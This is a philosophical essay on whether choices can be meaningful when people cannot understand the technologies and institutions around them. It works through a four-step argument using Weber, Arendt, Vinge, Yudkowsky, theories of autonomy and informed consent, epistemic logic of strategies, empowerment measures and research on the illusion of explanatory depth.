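# Meaningful Choice in a World Too Complex or Alien to Understand

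## The question and the argument behind it

For more than a century, philosophers, sociologists and writers on technology have asked whether people can run their own lives among things they do not understand. Usually someone understands those things, as a pharmacologist understands a drug that her patient cannot explain. The harder case is a world whose technologies and institutions no human can explain. Could people there still make choices that count as their own, and what would that world have to be like for them to do so?

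Suppose a clinic in a future city offers a woman with failing kidneys two implants, each of which has cured nearly everyone who received it. The same week, she votes on two plans for the city's housing and taxes, both of which have done well elsewhere. Machines designed the implants and the plans. No surgeon, engineer or official can tell her why any of them works, or what would happen if she had the implant removed after a year or the city adopted half of each plan. She can read the records and say yes or no, and nobody forces her. The records give her some reason to choose, so she is better off than someone drawing a card face down, but she is worse off than an ordinary patient because there is nobody she could ask for an explanation.

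In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for people who write about utopias, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that fictional utopias tend to offer "more and more neat buttons that do less and less comprehensible things for you". He wanted authors to ask what the inhabitants could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies or with tools they understand how to build. According to a readers' summary of his 2008 post *Living By Your Own Strength*, he argued that people are estranged from their surroundings partly because they neither understand their tools nor could make them. He added that civilisation needs specialists for now, but that a richer future could give people room to regain skills.

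Two readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that our ancestors already divided their labour. The other would rather buy tools from someone who makes them perfectly and get on with living. That seems right as a defence of present-day specialisation, but it assumes a maker who knows the trade, and the woman's implant has no such maker.

### The argument in four steps

Call a choice meaningful when the options are real, the outcome depends on the chooser, and the chooser grasps enough to have a reason for preferring one option. Comprehension is the ability to say correctly how a thing would behave if its conditions, or one's own actions, were different. It comes in degrees. With those two notions the case against the alien world runs as follows:

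1. A choice is meaningful only if the chooser grasps the options and their consequences well enough.
2. In a sufficiently alien world people could not grasp them.
3. Nothing else, such as advice, trust or good results, makes up for that.
4. So people in such a world would lack meaningful choice.

The argument depends heavily on what "well enough" means in step 1. If it means being able to build the thing, hardly anyone makes a meaningful choice when buying a phone. If it means knowing which button brings which result, the woman in the clinic meets the standard, since she has the records. The argument needs a standard somewhere between these two, and a reason for setting it there.

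Step 2 is true by definition if "sufficiently alien" means too strange to grasp. The substantive claim is that people might come to live in such a world, and that they would fail to grasp the consequences of their choices there as well as the machinery.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2 alone if the chooser must personally do all the understanding. The argument needs step 3 because many people who doubt the conclusion will doubt that requirement. They think a person can choose well by delegating the understanding to someone or something else, or by judging results, as people do in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's story of an automated economy.

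Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) gives some support to steps 1 and 3. He writes that living by one's own strength means steering one's own future while "being able to grasp some of the relation between my actions and their consequences". This requires only partial understanding. He then imagines a powerful AI that wants a certain person to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the other $250. By one measure she made 99.975% of the money herself, but by another she made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing.

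If she earns *e* dollars, the AI's policy leaves her with *e* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, so her effort doesn't affect her total unless she earns more than a million. A second AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 on top of her earnings, which leaves her with $1,000,000 + *e*. The second AI helps her more, yet every dollar she earns still adds to her total. Yudkowsky sympathizes with the second arrangement, and anyone who agrees has a reason to deny that good results can replace steering.

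The example is about control, though, and only indirectly about comprehension. The woman with the $250 could understand the AI's policy perfectly and still have no control. If she didn't understand the policy, she also couldn't find out that she had no control. A gift of $250 looks the same whether it is a one-off present or part of a guarantee, and to tell them apart she must know what the AI would have done had she slacked off.

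### Three ways for a world to be too alien

There might be truths or concepts that human minds could never grasp, however long they tried. Philosophers call this limit cognitive closure. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, illustrates it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He calls a mind that surpasses people only in speed "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed, though he admits that it is hard to say precisely how.

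Weak superhumanity presents a different kind of problem, in which people could understand something but lack the time or capacity. Vinge's example is a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers' minds. A person would need about 2,700 years to think through what the machine thinks in a day, even if she could follow every step. A large volume of material has the same effect as speed. *Free to Optimize* observes that no single person can know all the regulations of a modern legal system any more.

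Salem Lahlou's *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) extends the idea to whole societies. Lahlou describes a state in which the mental demands of AI-driven systems overwhelm individuals, institutions and governments, and wear down their capacity to decide well. He also describes a loop in which overloaded institutions govern AI badly and badly governed AI adds to the load. The paper argues from other people's research and does not measure overload, so it makes the loop plausible without showing how strong it is. Its remedies include filters, summaries and independent audits, which could help people who are short of time but would do little for anyone who could never understand the matter at all.

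A world can also contain experiences and values that nobody can yet imagine. *31 Laws of Fun* has Benjamin Franklin arrive in the present, where some things delight him and others horrify and disgust him, and Yudkowsky holds that this is because the world has improved. Someone might understand how a new way of living works and predict all its outward effects, yet have no reason to prefer it because she doesn't know whether she would come to value it. A commenter on the essay reasonably asked how anyone knows that Franklin's horror would be mistaken. The same question applies to anyone who must choose such a life before having the values by which its inhabitants judge it. Yudkowsky expects the shock "at least at first", however, so Franklin might come to accept what horrified him.

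Only cognitive closure fully justifies the words "could not" in step 2. People who lack time might catch up if the world slowed down or someone simplified it. People facing unfamiliar values might learn them by living with them, although by then they will already have made the choice.

### Weber, Arendt and Vinge

In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in 1917, the sociologist Max Weber asks whether his listeners know more about the conditions of their lives than members of tribal societies do, and answers that they hardly do. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what sets the car in motion, and he does not need to know, because he can count on how it behaves and plan accordingly. Weber also bets that almost every economist in the hall would explain differently why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less.

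Weber argues that modern people know, or at least believe, that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". On this view, no mysterious, incalculable forces are at work, and people can in principle master everything by calculation. Weber calls this the disenchantment of the world. *Science as a calling and as a profession* (2024) traces the lecture's themes through his work from 1911 onward.

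The streetcar passenger poses a problem for step 1, because he plans his day well without knowing how the car works. His planning depends on the car running regularly, and would work just as well if he were wrong to think he could learn this. The possibility of learning provides recourse when things go wrong, because somebody can repair the car and a suspicious passenger can study enough to check what the experts tell him. The woman in the clinic can rely on her implant as he relies on his car, but she has lost that recourse. Weber's money example suggests that it was already unreliable for institutions in 1917, because a citizen who wanted to learn how money works would have found that the experts disagreed.

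*Free to Optimize* makes a point related to the one about magic. Yudkowsky writes that people understand how gravity works and know that it does not adapt to individuals, so they do not pray to it, but they would pray to anything that resembled a god. He therefore suggests stable rules that people can understand and use to make plans.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), was less sure that people could always learn if they wished. Her prologue moves from the 1957 satellite launch to a crisis within the sciences. Scientists can demonstrate their truths in formulas and prove them through technology, but can no longer put them into ordinary speech. She writes that we may "forever be unable to understand" the things we are able to do, and may need machines to think and speak for us. If know-how and thought have parted for good, she argues, people would become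 helpless slaves of their know-how, more than of their machines. She adds that nobody yet knows whether the situation is final.

Arendt's test of understanding is whether people can think and speak about what they are doing, which is stricter than whether they can say what would happen if things were different. A physicist who correctly calculates how an atom would behave under other conditions meets the weaker standard but may fail hers. Her reason is political. She holds that people who live together find meaning only in what they can talk about with one another, and she distrusts the political judgement of scientists because they move in a world where speech has lost its power. She considers how to use new scientific knowledge a political question, which people can hardly leave to professional scientists or professional politicians. This bears directly on step 3, because even excellent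 advice would not be enough if the advisers could not explain their reasons in words that citizens could argue over.

Vinge moved the problem from human science to nonhuman minds. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Past that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable before long. His explanation starts from a human advantage over other animals. Other animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Comprehension consists of this ability, and Vinge in effect feared that people would lose their lead in it.

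Even in his hopeful scenario, people would not fully understand their world. If they could build a willing servant with a thousand times their abilities, the result would be "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". He adds that one of his wishes might be to become one of these gods.

Vinge acknowledges that he can offer only analogies for what follows the arrival of such minds. His wall also keeps people in the present from foreseeing the future, whereas step 2 requires that people living in that future be lost in it. A medieval farmer could not have foreseen the streetcar, yet Weber's passenger rides it without trouble. Step 2 therefore depends on the comparison with the dog, but whether people would be to a strongly superhuman mind what dogs are to people is the question in dispute.

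### Why an AI model is opaque even to its makers

The nearest thing today to one of Yudkowsky's buttons is a trained AI model. The kind behind a chatbot is a formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns a text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its makers design the general shape of the formula and the training procedure, but they do not write the weights. Training typically starts with random weights, measures the error *L* on some examples, and shifts each weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error: the new *w* is *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. The computer repeats this over vast amounts of text, and further training then favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The procedure does not require the weights to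 correspond to reasons a person would recognise. Even with enough transparency to print every weight and trace every multiplication, the makers may therefore still be unable to say why the model recommended one implant over another. They can learn something about its behaviour by changing the input and running it again. They can also ask it for its reasons, but the reply is more output from the same formula and may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation. This opacity comes from complexity, since each step is simple arithmetic. Whether some models also work with concepts that no human could grasp is an open question.

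## What makes a choice meaningful, and whether ignorance takes it away

According to step 1 of the argument, a choice is meaningful only if the chooser understands the options and their consequences well enough. How much understanding is enough depends partly on what people mean by having a choice. They may mean that an option exists, that a person can use it, or that she chooses it autonomously.

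Suppose a firm enrols its staff in a pension plan and lets anyone leave by returning a form. An employee who has never heard of the form still has the option of leaving, since nobody would stop her, but she can't use it until she finds out about it. A colleague knows about the form but leaves the envelope unopened for years. He could have left at any time, yet it would be odd to say that he chose the plan. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses such defaults and distinguishes a loss of agency, which occurs when the available choices and their stakes exceed people's limited capacities, from a loss of autonomy, which occurs when somebody else's framing determines where they end up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* similarly distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether a person can act, from autonomy, which concerns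 whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic.

### Two standards for an autonomous choice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential list of what autonomy requires in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Philopedia's encyclopedia entry on the book gives his conditions as options, mental abilities such as planning and grasping the means to one's goals, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why options matter, Raz describes two people who make choices all day but don't lead autonomous lives. One is a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide little more than when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The other is a woman hunted by a wild beast on an island, where everything she decides is about staying alive.

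Raz lists comprehension under mental abilities, but it also affects the options. He remarks that hundreds of identical houses offer hardly any choice compared with a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. To a buyer who can't tell the flat from the house, the two might as well be identical. Wall, who disagrees with Raz on several points, writes in *Autonomy and Options* that an adequate range of options requires considerably more than people commonly suppose. He also thinks that environments that support autonomy have a conservative side, which conflicts with eagerly welcoming technological change.

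Doctors have to know when a patient's consent counts, so medical ethics needed a working standard. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp hold that a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Full understanding would mean grasping every relevant truth about the act and the possible consequences of doing it or not doing it. Hardly anyone understands surgery that well before consenting to it, so Faden and Beauchamp ask for substantial understanding, in which the patient grasps the material facts, roughly those she would think worth considering in her decision.

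By this standard, a patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on nerve cells, but probably not without knowing that it carries a small risk of death. Because the test depends on what matters to the patient, one patient may know enough to consent while another with the same knowledge does not.

### A safe whose code you do not know

Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* describes a robber standing in front of a bank safe whose code is 23087. If he types the right code, the safe opens, and if he types a wrong one, the vault door shuts him in. He can type 23087, and he knows that some code would work, but he doesn't know which one.

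Let *O*(*x*) stand for "typing *x* opens the safe" and K for "the robber knows that". Then K∃*x* *O*(*x*) is true, because he knows that some code opens the safe. But ∃*x* K *O*(*x*) is false, because there is no particular code that he knows opens the safe. The formulas differ only in the order of K and ∃. If the code has five digits, he can't distinguish between 100,000 situations, one for each code the banker might have set. A different code works in each, so no single code works in all of them. He also knows that "the right code" opens the safe, but this description doesn't help him because he has to type the digits.

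Logicians call knowledge of the form K∃*x* *de dicto* and knowledge of the form ∃*x* K *de re*. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) connects this distinction with the one between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. According to *Beyond knowing that* (2016), attempts to express knowing how by simply adding a knowledge operator to a standard logic of ability can produce a system that only expresses knowing that some strategy works.

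The logic in question, alternating-time temporal logic, treats a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every state of the world. One rule for the robber reads "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on. It always opens the safe, but he can't follow it. Most logicians who work on this problem therefore admit only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart: if *q* ~ *q*′, then *s*(*q*) = *s*(*q*′). Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, listed here from weakest to strongest:

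1. The robber might happen to behave in a way that opens the safe, even if no strategy he could follow describes that behaviour.
2. Some strategy he could follow would open it, whether or not he knows this.
3. He knows that some such strategy exists.
4. He knows of a particular strategy that it would open the safe.

At lunchtime the robber has everything on this list except the last item. He would need one uniform strategy that succeeds from every state he considers possible to have that too. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) calls this "subjective" ability, as opposed to "objective" ability, which is having a strategy that succeeds from the state he is actually in.

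A person can gain an objective ability without doing or learning anything. Before the banker sets the code, no strategy that the robber could follow is sure to open the safe. Once the banker has set it, entering that code is sure to work, so the robber has gained the objective ability to open the safe. An ability that people can gain in this way seems too weak to make a choice meaningful.

In most real choices, however, people don't know a strategy that is certain to work. A patient who picks the treatment with a 95% success rate doesn't know that it will cure her, but she still has an excellent reason to pick it. Jamroga and Ågotnes also let somebody else identify the strategy, as when a company carries out its consultants' plan. Step 3 of the argument holds only if relying on someone else in this way isn't good enough.

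### Does ignorance limit freedom, or only its use?

Everyone agrees that the robber can't get at the money at will, but philosophers disagree about whether he lacks the freedom to open the safe or has it and can't use it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that ignorance and poverty reduce the worth of a person's liberty but not the liberty itself. Defenders of "negative" liberty hold that a person loses liberty only when other people reduce her options.

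Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, argues that ignorance limits liberty itself. He imagines a prisoner who doesn't know that the combination to his cell door is 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. Nobody prevents him from pressing any keys he likes, so he is free to press those seven. But pressing them is the same action as opening the lock, and the philosopher Ian Carter, whom Garnett mainly criticizes, treats two descriptions of one action as one liberty. Garnett concludes that Carter must accept one of two odd claims: either the prisoner is free to open the lock, so his captors have failed to imprison him, or he is not free to press the keys, though nothing stops him. Garnett prefers an account on which a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

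Garnett's second argument is about measuring freedom. He points out that people who are free to assemble only for five minutes a year on a mountain top don't have freedom of assembly, so to say whether people have it, we must be able to say how much of it they have. Counting liberties is difficult because every action fits an unlimited number of true descriptions. A footballer's winning goal, for example, might also be the only thing he did at the moment an asteroid hit Alpha Centauri. If each description adds a liberty, everyone is infinitely free. Garnett answers that the footballer never had the liberty to time an action to the asteroid, because he had no idea when it would hit and couldn't have done it if he tried.

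The consequences of an action raise the same difficulty because they continue indefinitely. Carter counts only the foreseeable ones, which Garnett finds arbitrary because Carter otherwise denies that ignorance limits freedom. Matthew Kramer, another defender of the negative view, weights each consequence by its probability and leaves out those to which nobody can confidently assign one. Garnett objects that Kramer has moved from asking how free a person is to asking how well anyone can measure that freedom.

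Carter's side could reply to the prison example that the prisoner is free to open the lock, but that this is one way out among ten million combinations, which leaves him about as unfree as most people would say he is. Garnett's account also needs a time limit, which he doesn't discuss. A prisoner who tried one combination every five seconds, day and night, would get through all ten million in about 579 days. If the lock never changes and wrong attempts carry no penalty, he would succeed if he tried, so he is at liberty to leave within about nineteen months but not to leave tonight.

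The dispute matters most for deciding who has a complaint. According to Garnett, most present-day defenders of negative liberty count ignorance as an obstacle when other people are responsible for it. On their view, a manufacturer who keeps an implant's workings secret may limit the patient's liberty, but complexity alone does not. On Garnett's view, both do. Stanley Benn defended the narrower use of the word "liberty", arguing that people talk about freedom to voice grievances and that it makes no sense to ask for a justification where nobody could have made things otherwise. Garnett accepts that people use the word to voice grievances but denies that this is its only use. The answer could affect the case for a legal right to an explanation, but step 1 doesn't depend on it, because someone who can't deliberately open the door tonight lacks a meaningful choice about leaving tonight on either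 view.

### Eight levers

A woman faces a panel of eight unlabelled levers. Each produces a different outcome, and she wants one outcome in particular. If she pulls one lever at random, her chance of getting it is 1 in 8. If she first learns which half of the panel the right lever is in, her chance rises to 1 in 4. She still couldn't build the panel or explain how any lever works, but she now has a reason to pull some levers rather than others.

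If the wiring stays fixed, she can try each lever in turn. She will need (1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 pulls on average and never more than eight, and she will learn what each lever she pulls does, which helps if she later wants a different outcome. If a machine reshuffles the wiring after every pull, each pull has a 1 in 8 chance of success. She then needs eight pulls on average, has about a 34% chance of still being without her outcome after eight, and has no better odds on the next pull even after a thousand. Experience makes up for ignorance only if the wiring stays fixed and she can tolerate the mistakes. The robber's code stays the same throughout lunch, but he can't learn it by trial and error because he gets only one try.

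How much control does the panel give her? Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure that applies to any agent with senses and a means of acting. They define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

*C* = max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a*, *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that *a* leads to the sensed state *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of *s*. With fixed wiring, each lever leads to its outcome with certainty. Pulling all eight levers equally often gives the maximum, with *p*(*s*) = 1/8 and a capacity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With reshuffled wiring, every lever leads to every outcome with probability 1/8, so the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the capacity is 0.

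The measure requires that the agent can perceive the effects of her actions. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that a person can make fire without ever noticing, which adds nothing to her empowerment. But the measure doesn't require her to know in advance which action has which effect. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, distinguishes the pattern of actions that reaches the maximum from what an agent who seeks empowerment does. The 3 bits therefore include control that the woman in front of the panel can't yet use.

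The reshuffled panel's score of 0 also depends on what the woman can see. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the states of the world and then calculates the capacity, from context-dependent empowerment, which calculates the capacity in each state and then averages. The reshuffled panel's context-dependent empowerment is 3 bits, because at any given moment its eight levers do eight different things. That figure would be right for someone who could read the wiring before each pull. If we averaged over every wiring the woman considers possible, her first pull on the fixed panel would also score 0. Klyubin and colleagues note that knowing the state of the channel may increase its capacity, and in this example the capacity rises from 0 to 3 bits.

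Empowerment can also count control that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with three steps and one of four possible goals. A robot can either let her operate seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals, or freeze the switches and let her reach whichever goal she has. Her empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and about 3.7 bits in the second, so a robot built to maximise it would give her the switches.

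Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with individual power, a measure that Heitzig and Potham devised. In its simplest form, individual power is log₂ Σ *C*(*g*), where *C*(*g*) is the chance that a person would attain goal *g* if she pursued it. That chance depends on how she would act, which depends on what she knows. The last column shows her individual power when the possible goals are the eight outcomes and she is allowed a single pull. The second row assumes that for any outcome she might want, she would know which half of the panel to choose from.

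| Wiring, and what she knows | Chance on one pull | Average pulls needed | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, she knows nothing | 1/8 | 4.5 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Fixed, she knows the right half | 1/4 | 2.5 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Fixed, she knows every lever | 1 | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Reshuffled after every pull | 1/8 | 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Individual power measures what a person can bring about on purpose now, while empowerment on a fixed panel is closer to what she could bring about once she had learned what the levers do. We would need both measures to judge whether people in an alien world could still choose, because they may be able to close a large gap between the two by learning.

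Believing something false can be worse than knowing nothing. Suppose each lever on the panel is labeled with the outcome of a different lever. A woman who trusts the labels never gets what she wants on the first pull, whereas a blind guess would have worked 1 time in 8. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through a version with two goals, in which an interface that delivers the intended goal 90% of the time delivers it 0% of the time once someone swaps the connections. An observer could still infer the user's goal from the results just as well as before. The mislabeled panel stays the same from one pull to the next, so a few surprises would correct the woman's beliefs if she was paying attention.

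### Understanding without control

Understanding a choice isn't enough to make it meaningful either. Suppose the woman in Yudkowsky's example could earn any of eight amounts, from nothing to $700,000 in steps of $100,000, depending on how hard she works. Because the AI tops up her earnings to $1,000,000, she has no control over her total, however well she understands the arrangement.

Her eight levels of effort all lead to the same total, so her empowerment over that total is 0 bits, the same as at the reshuffled panel. If the AI instead gave her a flat million on top of her earnings, the eight levels would lead to eight different totals, and her empowerment would be 3 bits.

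She does benefit from understanding the arrangement. Because she knows that money is no reason to work, she can spend the year painting or work for pleasure. A woman in her position who didn't understand the AI's policy might wear herself out for a sum she would get anyway.

### How much grasp step 1 can demand

A choice can be meaningful under one description and arbitrary under another. If nothing on the panel can hurt her, the woman who knows only that one lever in eight does what she wants has a good reason to pull a lever, but no reason to pull the third rather than the fifth. The kidney patient choosing between two implants that no one can explain is in much the same position. The records give her a strong reason to have an implant, but if both implants have the same record, nothing she knows favours either one, and she might as well toss a coin.

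That suggests a minimum for meaningful choice. The chooser must know of at least one difference she cares about between the probable results of two of her options. She must be right about it, as the false labels show, and the difference must depend on what she does. She doesn't need to know the mechanism that produces it. Requiring that would rule out consent to most anaesthetics, and it's hard to see what patients would gain from having their consent disqualified.

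The minimum is too low for grave decisions, and here Faden and Beauchamp's material facts are a better guide. Nobody can tell the kidney patient what would happen if she had the implant removed after a year. If she has no thought of removing it, that gap may not matter to her decision. If she distrusts the clinic and wants a way back, it matters a great deal, and a 99% cure rate doesn't fill it. The amount of knowledge she needs in advance also goes up as mistakes become harder to undo. With a lever she can pull again tomorrow she can start out almost ignorant and learn as she goes, but with the robber's vault she can't. (Choices whose outcomes a person cannot even imagine raise a further difficulty, since an accurate forecast might not tell her whether to want them.)

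On this reading, step 1 is true but too weak to support the argument. Machines that nobody can explain threaten meaningful choice only when they also leave people unable to predict the consequences they care about, or unable to discover those consequences before it is too late to choose again.

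## What it is to comprehend something, and how far human comprehension reaches

A fisherman with a tide table can predict high water to within a few minutes, and check the table from the quay, without knowing why the sea rises. A teacher can tell him that the moon pulls on the water, and he may repeat this all his life and still not know how that pull could fill a harbour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard would expect such a person to keep asking until he grasped how the cause produces the effect.

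Now the town proposes a barrier across the estuary, and the fisherman has a vote. His table describes the estuary without a barrier, so it doesn't help him decide. He needs someone who can tell him, before the barrier is built, how the water would behave if the estuary were different.

According to step 2 of the argument, people in a sufficiently alien world could not grasp their options and the consequences. They might still be able to predict and verify a great deal. They would be in the fisherman's position, with nobody to ask about the barrier.

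### The what-if test

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm builds an account of understanding on such questions in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. He borrows a case from Pritchard in which a family's house burns down and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring was to blame. The boy believes the chief, who is right. Pritchard says the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

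Grimm replies that it depends on what the boy does with the information. If he only repeats it, he has gained very little. If he sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, he understands the fire a little, though the chief understands it much better. Grimm gives the similar example of a cook who correctly blames onions for making his eyes water. A chemist who knows that sulphur compounds in the onions are responsible can add that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect, and that an onion without them would not.

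Alison Hills describes someone who believes, on good authority, that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods. He may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills says he lacks "cognitive control", the ability to use a reason as well as accept it.

Understanding seems to be a matter of degree. As Grimm points out, if the boy must know how wires start fires, then the chemist must presumably know the physics beneath the chemistry, and hardly anyone would understand anything. But the test sets no threshold for how much understanding is enough. Someone facing a choice has to ask which what-if questions bear on it, much as Faden and Beauchamp ask which facts a patient would think worth considering.

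In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) says that people show they understand something by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to others. Some people can control or predict something without being able to say how they do it. Science also requires people to state the principles, which is closer to what Arendt wanted from citizens.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can hand understanding to another. Myles Burnyeat thought that telling people things passes on knowledge but does not pass on understanding in the same way. Grimm's counterexample is a man who arrives late and says "traffic". His friend then understands why he is late, because she already knows that traffic delays journeys. Without that background, she could only have repeated his true explanation, like the boy who can only repeat what the fire chief said. The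 same goes for a kidney patient who hears a correct account of her implant in terms she doesn't know.

### Understanding as compression

Someone with a big enough book could pass the what-if test by looking up the answers. Suppose a machine prints a tide table for every barrier that anyone could build, and the fisherman turns to the right page. His answers are all correct, but most people would hesitate to say that he understands the tide.

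The mathematician Gregory Chaitin holds that comprehension is compression. He measures the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A few lines of code will print the first million digits of π, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For Chaitin, a scientific theory is a program that reproduces the data, and it explains the data only if it is shorter than the data.

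In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld explains human understanding as a kind of compression. Roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. The word "useful" matters because a zip file is also short and accurate, but nobody can answer questions by looking at one.

On this view, some things have no explanation for anybody. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that short. If the workings of an alien world were like most of these strings, no mind could explain them, however large, and neither could the machines that ran that world. That seems unlikely for anything a machine has designed to work reliably, since reliable behaviour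 is itself a pattern, though the shortest accurate description might still run to a million pages.

People also couldn't be sure that they lived in such a world. Chaitin showed that a consistent formal theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain bound, which depends on the theory. People who fail to find a short explanation generally can't conclude that none exists.

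A short description may also have consequences that take a long time to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has determined from them whether White can force a win. Similarly, a person could know every rule of an institution and still be unable to say what a given action would lead to.

### What it does, how it responds and how it works

The woman who is considering a kidney implant could know different things about it:

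| What she knows | A question she could answer | Where she could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| What it does for her | Will it clean my blood? | Other patients' records |
| How it responds to her | What happens if I fast, or have it taken out after a year? | Trials and her own experience |
| How it works inside | What would happen in conditions that nobody has tried? | A theory that she or someone else can apply |

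*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a loudspeaker who asks "How does this work?" He wants instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would annoy him. The article suggests that people who know how to operate a device may mistake this for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour.

For most choices, it is enough to know how a thing responds, as it is for Weber's streetcar passenger. But a driver has learned how her car responds only on the roads she has driven, and the first icy morning may surprise her. Someone who understands friction could have warned her beforehand. Understanding how a thing works therefore matters most when conditions change.

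### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of how well they understand the inner workings of things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski both describe. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including a zipper and a can opener.

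Next, the participants wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these and rated their knowledge again. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and used it to re-rate their initial knowledge. Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell strongly from one round to the next across several studies, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

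Ratings of other kinds of knowledge held up much better. People were fairly accurate about whether they knew national capitals, the plots of films or how to cook pasta. If the participants had been overconfident in general, their ratings should have dropped for every kind of knowledge. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found the same contrast between devices and procedures in schoolchildren. Because the ratings measure confidence, part of the fall could come from people adopting a stricter standard after trying to explain something. A stricter standard can't explain everything, though, since people also make plain mistakes about familiar machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are often wrong about how pedals drive a bicycle.

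Keil suggests several causes. People looking at an object can inspect its parts, and they may mistake what they see for something they remember. They may learn what a car's brakes are for and assume that they also know how the brakes work. They can't easily test themselves, because it's seldom clear beforehand what a complete explanation would look like. They also rarely discover that they can't explain something, because they rarely have to try.

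These results bear on step 2 in two ways. People seem to judge their knowledge of procedures quite well, and procedures are much of what they need for everyday choices. But if they feel they understand machines they can't explain, they might not notice when the last person who can explain those machines retires. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as information becomes easier to get, because people may feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI would tell them. The essay offers no measurement of its own to support this prediction.

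### What a community knows

Few people have ever understood much of their surroundings alone. *Folkscience* (Keil 2003) describes people as having rough frameworks of expectation and filling the gaps by relying on what others know. Ylikoski adds that scientists do this too. A scientist who wants to judge what her discipline understands must assess people whose competence differs from hers, and her own feeling of understanding is no evidence of what they understand.

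William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that as a graduate student he distrusted his field's habit of relying on results that nobody had written down. But when he asked about these results, people would give him a proof or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge exists in the minds and social relationships of the people who think about a topic, and that documents are secondary.

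A community can therefore comprehend something that none of its members comprehends alone, provided that someone can answer each question and the person asking can find them and understand the answer. The last condition is hard to meet. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture on the same parts. The reverse was true of other parts.

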